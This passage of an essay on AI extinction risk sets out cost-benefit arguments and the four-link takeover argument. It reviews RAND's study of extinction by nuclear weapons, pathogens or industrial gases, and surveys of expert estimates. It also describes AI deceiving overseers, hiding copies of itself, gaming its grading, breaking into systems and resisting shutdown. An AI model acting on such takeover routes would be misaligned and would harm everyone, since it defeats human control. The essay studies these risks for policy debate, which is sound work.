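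Another problem is that officials derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, typically around one in 10,000. If the same value applied to larger risks, each American would have to pay $14,200 to avert a 0.1-percentage-point risk, or $56,800 for a family of four. Averting a full percentage point of risk would cost $142,000 each, well above the country's average annual output per person. People can't pay more than they have, so the amount they would pay per unit of risk reduction must fall at some point as the risk grows.

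A death from extinction might also deserve a higher value than the usual one. A bicycle helmet protects only its wearer, but extinction would also kill the wearer's children and friends. Shulman and Thornley note that American and British officials have recommended valuing cancer deaths above accidental ones because cancer is a worse way to die, and they would extend the higher value to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues. We don't know which adjustment is larger. The $4.8 trillion is best read as evidence that governments should spend far more than they do, rather than as a budget.

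Finally, the same method supports spending on other neglected disasters, in some cases on firmer evidence. Economists have estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad occur about once a century, so we can make this estimate without guessing about an event that has never happened.

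Nuclear war also ranks higher when only people alive now count. Ord gives full-scale nuclear war about a 5% chance this century, but only a 0.1% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Someone concerned with living people should worry about the 5%, rather than mainly about the 0.1% as a longtermist would. The cost-benefit argument thus puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, much as the one-sentence statement of 2023 did.

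The cost-benefit test doesn't put any of the measures on Shulman and Thornley's list above work on near-term harms. A government that applied the test consistently would fund everything whose benefits exceeded its costs, and correcting the hospital software that Obermeyer's team studied might well do more good per dollar than anything on the list.

### Price's low bar

Some people reject such sums because the probabilities are too uncertain to multiply. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) offers an argument that needs only a rough idea of the probability: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price was answering the June 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop discussing an AI doomsday and attend to today's risks.

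The rule follows from comparing two kinds of mistake. Doctors in an emergency room investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than examining ten without. Criminal courts accept the opposite mistake and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases the more serious mistake determines who has to prove what. Dismissing a real risk of extinction would be about as serious as a mistake can be, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it. They have to show that their chance of being wrong is small enough for a danger of that size.

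Price's example of getting this wrong is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that freezing weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials said they were appalled by the advice, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded with seven people aboard. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while engineers at the agency thought the chance was closer to one in 100.

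Price suggests commercial flying as a better standard for AI. It has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, which he treats as a very crude upper limit on the risk of extinction we should accept. But the level of risk we should accept is different from the level at which we should start investigating, and the right threshold depends on the response it would commit us to. A one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of research but hardly a reorganisation of the world economy.

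Price considers the fanaticism objection that a rule like this would let anyone forbid anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. He replies that the probabilities leading researchers give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection for anyone who takes those researchers seriously, but not for critics who think their numbers are baseless. Those critics still have to say whether they think the probability is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, points out that people who confidently dismiss the danger rarely make this clear.

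Price's conclusion is modest. He wants the same institutions to deal with immediate and catastrophic risks together, and he thinks the two camps had no need to quarrel. His argument gives *Nature*'s editors a strong reason not to call the subject fearmongering, but it doesn't establish what a parliament should prohibit. It works best where a false alarm would do little harm. Ten years of research on a danger that turns out not to exist would waste some money and researchers' time, but a ten-year halt to AI over the same false alarm could also delay cures that would have saved people's lives.

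### The lives that delay would cost

MacAskill raised this difficulty in a 2022 reply to Alexander. He warned that people who learned how much AI might matter, but didn't care about future generations, could decide that a chance at near-immortality was worth the danger and want AI sooner. Four years later Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make longtermists cautious, calculated what such people should want.

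Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. Without it, the patient will die anyway. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If launching superintelligence immediately had a chance x of killing everyone, it would still raise average life expectancy whenever:

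(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. For most combinations of risk and research progress, the best delay is under ten years. People should wait longer if they care less about distant years of their lives, or if they would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. His general advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means finishing the system quickly and then pausing, usually for some months or a few years, before anyone uses it widely. He expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the finished system to test.

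About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is nearly 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of it. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 8 points. When Bostrom also counted future people in *Astronomical Waste*, just over a millionth of a point was enough to justify a delay that long. Anyone who wants a long pause for the sake of people alive now therefore has to believe either that it would make AI much safer or that superintelligence would save far fewer lives.

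There are good reasons to doubt the second figure. No one has shown that a superintelligence could stop ageing, and people who call extinction by AI too speculative to plan for can't consistently count on cures from AI. Bostrom's model also exaggerates the harm of short delays. It converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number.

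In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström raises a more basic objection. He doubts that ordinary people want what the model maximises, and expects most would find it absurd to accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He also says that he cares about future generations, and that a calculation that ignores this concern doesn't reflect even the wishes of people alive now.

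Bostrom says that his calculations alone don't imply any policy recommendation. He lists many ways in which a pause might go wrong, for example by pushing research into military programmes or requiring a police apparatus to enforce it. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered.

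His calculations affect the case for some measures much more than others. Research on AI safety needn't delay anything, and it makes an early launch less dangerous, so people who care only about the living have reason to fund it whether or not they want superintelligence soon. A permanent ban on superintelligence is much harder to justify if only the living count, unless the danger stays extremely high.

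### What longtermism still adds

Passing a government's cost-benefit test is much easier than being the best use of a donor's money. The American government will pay $14.2 million to save a life, while bednets save one for about $4,000. The table takes Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI, but counts only the 8 billion people alive now:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
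|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | $125,000 |

Even if only people alive now count, spending on AI safety does more good than spending on bednets when the chance of extinction is 1% or more. It does less good when the chance is below about 0.3%, so Nanda's threshold of 1% is high enough, but not by a wide margin.

The result also depends on spending early, before returns fall. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested the claims in Alexander's and Nanda's posts and argued that people may need to value future generations to put existential risk ahead of every near-term cause. A commenter on Lifland's post guessed that after the first billion dollars or so, each further dollar might achieve 10 to 100 times less. At 100 times less, even a 10% risk gives a cost of $12,500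 per life, and a donor who counts only the living should buy bednets. Longtermism therefore matters more for how much to spend than for whether to spend anything. Jones found the same pattern in his model. In its middle case, the selfish person spends 15.8% of income on safety, and someone who also values one future generation as large as the present one spends 29.5%.

Shulman and Thornley imagine a strong longtermist government going much further. It would pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. They think voters would throw such a government out, and that it would gain surprisingly little, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones partly address the same risks. For example, suppose there is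 a 1% risk that an engineered virus escapes and ends civilisation. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape, and early detection would halve the chance that an escaped virus ends civilisation. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted would remove only a quarter of a point.

Refuges are the clearest exception. They would hardly help people alive today, because only a few could fit inside, but they would allow the survivors to start again. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide whether to build them, since a cost-benefit analysis can count citizens' moral commitments. If longtermists persuaded Americans to give an average of $5 a year for the distant future, the government would have about $1.65 billion a year to build refuges.

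Longtermism makes the most difference when the probability is very small. Under Jones's other middle assumptions, a selfish person who believed the risk was 0.1% would spend nothing on reducing it. If the risk were only one in a million, the cost under the table's assumptions would be $12.5 million per living person saved, and almost any health charity would do better. If we also counted future lives, using Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, the cost would fall to $1,000 per life, and AI safety would be more cost-effective than bednets.

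## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and what the estimates rest on

How much people alive now would gain from AI safety depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and people who know the field well disagree widely about that. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects some of their estimates of p(doom), the probability of such a catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, interviewed by Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, compared its likelihood to that of aliens landing tomorrow and wiping people out.

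Some of these people are estimating the chance of literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control.

### The takeover argument, link by link

Most of the high estimates depend on an argument about loss of control, which has four links:

1. AI comes to surpass people at nearly all mental tasks.
2. At least one such system pursues goals that conflict with human interests.
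3. That system gains power in the world.
4. People can't stop it, and they die or permanently lose control of their future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the most confident version of the argument that AI will cause human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains their reasoning and where it falls short of proof.

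To support the first link, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies are trying to build superintelligence and expect to profit from it. AI may soon do the research that improves AI, and no law of physics keeps machines below human level. Few critics now deny that AI will surpass people at many tasks. Some doubt that these tasks add up to one general ability, and others, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, deny that the world will change as quickly as the models do.

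The second link starts from how developers make these systems. They adjust hundreds of billions of numbers until the system does well in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. A system trained to succeed will tend to act as though it wanted to succeed, much as a chess program guards its queen without feeling anything. But it may end up pursuing something its makers didn't intend. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it left people with other desires, such as a craving for ice cream. Goals that people state in words can go wrong too, as in the concrete coffins example.

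Kraus replies that the comparison with evolution leaves out the engineers. AI companies constantly pause, test the results and change their methods, which nobody could do with natural selection, and they need products that customers can use. Kraus also thinks that people might use today's AI to help make the next generation safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI clever enough to solve the problem would itself be too dangerous to trust. That would follow only if AI became useful for safety research and dangerous at about the same time, which they don't show.

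The Breakthrough Journal calls the idea of misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that ignores its instructions and hacks a website. It adds that humanity has no single set of interests with which a machine could align. Both points are fair criticisms of how people use the word, but the takeover argument needs only a system that acts against the intentions of everyone responsible for it, and people can recognise that without agreeing on ethics. The journal's factual objection is more serious. It notes that every well-known incident so far has involved models in training or in tests that pushed them to their limits, and that released products with reasonable safeguards have shown no clear sign of dangerous misalignment.

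To support the third link, people who fear a takeover often compare humanity with gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans do. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison depicts helplessness without explaining what a machine could do and how this would give it power over people who resist. Yudkowsky and Soares do try to explain this, saying that a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and discover weapons nobody has imagined. Kraus replies that people could put an obstacle at each step in their story. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could check who orders what, and cheaper AI systems could read a stronger one's messages for signs of a plot.

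The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on a longer version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true:

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
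| Some systems seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These six probabilities multiply to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. The result is very sensitive to modest changes in the estimates. Someone ten percentage points more pessimistic on every line (with the last at 100%) would get about 13%, and someone ten points more optimistic would get 1.6%. Nobody has measured any of the six numbers. The method is also biased toward a low total, because cautious people avoid giving a claim 98% even when they believe it, and multiplying six cautious numbers produces a small one. The table also leaves out misuse and other routes to catastrophe, which would add to the total.

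### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, arguing that formal debates reward clever put-downs more than truth. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, such as one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

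Pinker first argues against treating intelligence as one quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can know only what it learns by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that he needs no theory of intelligence, only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that its successors will be more intelligent still. In 2022 a critic noted that GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two on a table, and Pinker doubted that bigger models would fix such failures, but they did. Alexander also cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering.

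"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a spoof paper from 2017, parodies the argument that machines can't surpass human intelligence because "intelligence" has no single meaning. It argues that no machine can ever be larger than a person because "large" could mean tall, wide or heavy, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person in all three senses.

Alexander's argument about the trend is stronger than Pinker's. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect it to do so just below human level, and Pinker's earlier guesses about where it would stop were wrong. Pinker's remark about experiments is harder to answer. An AI that needs to know how a new virus spreads may have to grow the virus somewhere, which takes time, equipment and usually people. Greater intelligence reduces the number of experiments needed, but nobody knows by how much.

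Pinker also thinks that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. That objection works against the Terminator films but not against Bostrom, who argued that power is useful for almost any goal. Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter from IT之家, says Pinker admits he underestimated language models and didn't expect companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander also wants more safety research, along with an international agreement to slow AI down.

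In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) attacked *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Alexander helped write. In the worse of its endings, an AI named Consensus-1 cures diseases and ends poverty, and people come to trust it. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle, it releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker pointed out that the forecasters had called 2027 the most likely year and that 2027 was six weeks away. But they meant the most likely year for the breakthroughs in AI, not for the killing, and their median dates were later.

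Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. A story like *AI 2027* can't support a number like that, because every added detail, such as the drones, makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. *AI 2027* can show that a sequence of events contains no obvious impossibility, and its critics can check that sequence step by step.

### What RAND found when it tried to kill everyone

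In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation examined whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to refute it.

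An AI could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There also aren't enough warheads to poison all the farmland, so some people would survive.

The team judged extinction by disease plausible but difficult. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer than 8,000, the disease would have to kill more than 99.9999%. An AI could probably come close by combining several pathogens, but it would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

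Surprisingly, industrial gases could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. Some trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them would be enough, which is less than the weight of plastic made in a year. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles.

According to Vermeer, an AI could not cause human extinction by accident. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary machinery, both persuade people to help and hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. The study therefore supports its hypothesis less well than most people who cite it suppose.

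The Breakthrough Journal questions the assumption that an AI could secretly take over enough factories to overheat the planet but couldn't make more warheads. It also argues that extinction is the wrong test, since a nuclear war might kill billions and still leave survivors.

A more damaging objection is that RAND tested killing as a way for an AI to win, when the killing might come long after the AI had won. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of their subjects. Around 1900 the British governed nearly 300 million people in India through an elite civil service of about a thousand men, backed by an army made up mostly of Indians. An AI with power on that scale could take centuries to kill everyone, or could let people die out because it was using their land for something else. Survivors in remote places, who are the reason most of RAND's scenarios fall short of extinction, would then have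 nobody to rescue them. The last step may therefore be easy once the third link holds, but that doesn't make the third link any more likely.

### Checkpoints along the way

Even if AI could do all this in principle, people might notice the danger and stop it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in 2023. They say that the path to extinction by AI, which they don't call impossible, passes through several checkpoints, each of which would give people a warning and a chance to intervene.

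Their main example is that AI depends on people to mine metals, build chips, run power stations and lay cables. A superintelligence would know this, so it would protect humanity, much as sensible people protect the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to factories, and robots are improving much more slowly than software. Similarly, an AI could kill people on a huge scale if governments gave it control of their worst weapons, but citizens could oppose that whether or not superintelligence was near. Pinker made the same point when he wrote that anyone can imagine a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer, and that the way to deal with it is "don't build one".

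Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before superintelligence exists and those after. They have little faith in the later ones because a superintelligence might make money on financial markets, impersonate officials, break into military networks and hide copies of itself around the world. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do terrible damage. This reply persuades only people who already accept that intelligence brings such powers, which sceptics about the third link deny.

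Dependence is also weak protection, though, because a system that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, but not to obey them or leave them free. Humans, for example, depend on cattle and keep about 1.5 billion of them under human control.

Swoboda and colleagues have more hope that people could choose not to build superintelligence at all. That would require recognising a dangerous system in advance and agreeing not to build it. But they doubt that people will do either, because new models have shown abilities their makers didn't predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023.

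The people building AI systems have since recognised a checkpoint, which is more than Swoboda and colleagues expected, but getting governments to act on it has proved as hard as they feared. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea at once because it might give China the lead, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*.

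### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in autumn 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15% of those invited. Different groups, which the organisers chose at random, answered differently worded questions about extinction:

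| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The last row is more troubling. It covers only catastrophes that happen because people can't control AI, which can't be more likely than AI catastrophes of all kinds, yet its median is twice that of the broader question. Each question went to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if a change of wording can double the answer, we can't tell from the survey whether the profession puts the risk at 5% or 10%. The survey does show that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously, which sceptics sometimes deny.

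AI experts aren't necessarily skilled forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They spent months trying to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments. Afterwards, the typical AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

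The superforecasters' records may be a reason to trust them, but those records come from questions settled within months or a few years. Both groups also underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is evidence about the first link of the takeover argument, not the other three, because someone who misjudges how fast AI will learn mathematics may still be right about how likely it is to kill people.

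The institute later paid 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to study the question together for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20% and the sceptics' was about 0.12%, nearly as far apart as at the start. The two groups largely agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. They differed more over how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs, and no forecast for 2030 would settle those differences.

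Ignorance may explain some of the disagreement among AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many highly skilled engineers had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because learning about the ideas makes people worry, or because people who are already worried read more about them.

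Critics often reply that only about 3% of AI researchers name extinction as their greatest worry, a figure that seems to come from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. This doesn't conflict with a median estimate of 5%, because how likely researchers think extinction is and what worries them most are different questions. Suppose every researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction this century and a 95% chance of flooding the next election with lies. They could all name disinformation as their greatest worry, and the share naming extinction would then be zero.

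The time period also matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 would have had no reason to choose it as a concern. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power and by disinformation. If everyone had picked three at random, each kind would have got about 12.5%. Even the leading concern got only about twice that, so the experts hardly agreed on what to fear most.

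### What the evidence of 2026 adds

METR found that Anthropic's models have lately improved about twice as fast as before, which bears on the first link. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR judged that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to arrive. But METR measured well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR thought most informative. Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expects from future models, not what it has seen in current ones.

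In the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and no takeover followed. The story wasn't a prediction, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check the answers. Still, Kraus had complained that society in the story ignores every warning, with no serious testing and no regulation. When AI reached that level of mathematics in reality, senators were drafting bans and the evening news was covering AI safety.

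The evidence on the later links is more reassuring but also older. The *International AI Safety Report*, which experts from many countries wrote for governments, found that today's systems can't cause a loss of control, according to Axios. They would have to become much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding what they do, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out in February, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents showed crude forms of some of these abilities during the break-in, though they didn't resist shutdown.

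Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, is much more pessimistic. Forbes Australia reported that at a public lecture in Toronto in November he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reason concerns the second link. Developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and he thinks the models are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave no number for "high", and a takeover isn't the same as extinction. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of one that kills most people at 11%, so he thought then that about half of takeovers would leave most people alive.

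Talking Points Memo quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, as saying that Jacob Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon, although Marcus found Coxon's account of how the companies think disturbing and plausible. Marcus also complains that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting.

Extinction by 2030 looks much harder to defend than extinction this century. All four links would have to hold within about four years, and the last may require factories, robots or laboratories that AI doesn't control. When interviewers pressed Coxon for details, he mentioned a new virus and a hacking spree against infrastructure. GZERO Media calls such events crises rather than the end of civilisation, and RAND's work on pathogens supports this, since a single virus would almost certainly leave survivors.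 A takeover by 2030 is easier to imagine, because it needn't kill anyone at first. The evidence of 2026 should therefore raise one's estimates that AI will soon far surpass people and that a takeover will happen, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the takeover would succeed.

### Whether such numbers mean anything

Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". Vermeer's team doubted that such forecasts are much use in policymaking. Talking Points Memo compares them to late-night dormitory talk and recommends thinking about disasters people can picture, such as an AI seizing the power grid of the Pacific Northwest.

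When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, we can collect all the days with that forecast and see whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction this way. A 10% estimate can only describe how strongly a person believes extinction will happen, which in practice means how much they would give up to avoid it. Someone who says 10% but wouldn't spend a penny on prevention is either insincere or confused, but even a sincere estimate can be inaccurate.

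Past predictions of doom offer a partial substitute. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, each of which many people expected to destroy civilisation. None has, which may be a reason to discount the latest prediction, though the essay says each one needs judging on its own reasoning. The record is also biased, because if a prediction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Counting near misses would be a better test, and nuclear weapons have produced several.

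Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who fear AI have no standard argument that a critic could answer. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the matter, but the difficulty is real. If safe and deceptive models would both behave well, seeing a model behave well shouldn't change anyone's mind. People who fear a takeover can answer the complaint by saying in advance what would reassure them, such as a method of inspecting models that reliably finds hidden goals another team has planted.

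Arguments about how to respond to the risk of an AI catastrophe depend on how likely one is, even when they give no estimate. Vermeer's article in *Scientific American* rejects a shutdown of AI because people value its benefits and shouldn't give them up for a "highly uncertain catastrophe". That conclusion is sound if the chance is one in a million and very doubtful if it is one in five, so he must be assuming that it is fairly low. "The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence", in *Persuasion*, makes a similar assumption in arguing that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for instance by designing vaccines against any new virus. If Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and about 7% for everything else together are right, an AI that removed every other danger would still add more risk than it removed. If the risk from AI were 1%, it would need to remove only about a seventh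 of the other dangers to make humanity safer.

Without a trusted estimate of the risk, people can still work out how large it would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile, and then see whose estimates exceed that threshold. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about what $1 billion can achieve, AI safety does more good than bednets for people alive now if the chance of extinction is above about 0.3%. The typical superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is just above that, and the typical expert's 3% is well above it. This is a strong case for the early spending, provided the assumption about its effect is roughly right. A halt to AI lasting decades, however, would be wise if Yampolskiy is right and an enormous waste if Kaplan is, and governments can't use surveys to decide which of them to believe.

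Governments could also decide now which observations would change their minds, using the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe. A legislature might require companies to report when AI does most of their research without human direction, or when a model interferes with its own shutdown in a realistic test, and might decide in advance what companies must then stop doing. People who put the risk at 20% or at 0.1% could both support such a rule, since the second group expects it never to apply.

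## Whether attention to extinction takes anything from present harms

Some critics say that extinction warnings take legislators' time, newspaper space, donations and public sympathy away from people whom AI is already harming. Even a rule that never applies takes time to write. Whether this distraction argument is right does not depend only on whether the warnings are true, because a real danger can still draw too much attention, and false warnings do not necessarily take attention from present harms.

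The best-known version of the argument is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared doomsday talk to a magician's sleight of hand. Meanwhile, they wrote, autocratic governments were using facial recognition to track and oppress people, and biased software could deny people welfare, medical care or asylum.

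The editors argue that stories about an all-powerful machine make countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They say such stories also let a small, uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, has reposted the two paragraphs containing this argument. The editors relied on conversations with frustrated researchers rather than on measurements.

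Swoboda and colleagues rewrote the argument as premises that people can check. In their version, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Political leaders write bills about AI that doesn't exist yet.

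Another premise is that discussion of existential risk distracts people from present harms if it has these effects. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth better than open letters about extinction do. Industry executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in policy on their industries, and they usually played down the danger.

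The seven researchers conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might reduce discrimination but do nothing about loss of control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so their conclusion needs checking against other evidence.

Shifting attention to extinction risk is a distraction only if that risk matters less than present harms. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to the editorial, makes Huw Price's point about the harm of wrongly dismissing extinction risk. But we can ask whether attention shifts at all without first settling how likely extinction is. The answer may differ for public concern, news coverage, money and law.

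### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They registered their hypotheses beforehand so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

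Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

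Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Not every study used all three ratings. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
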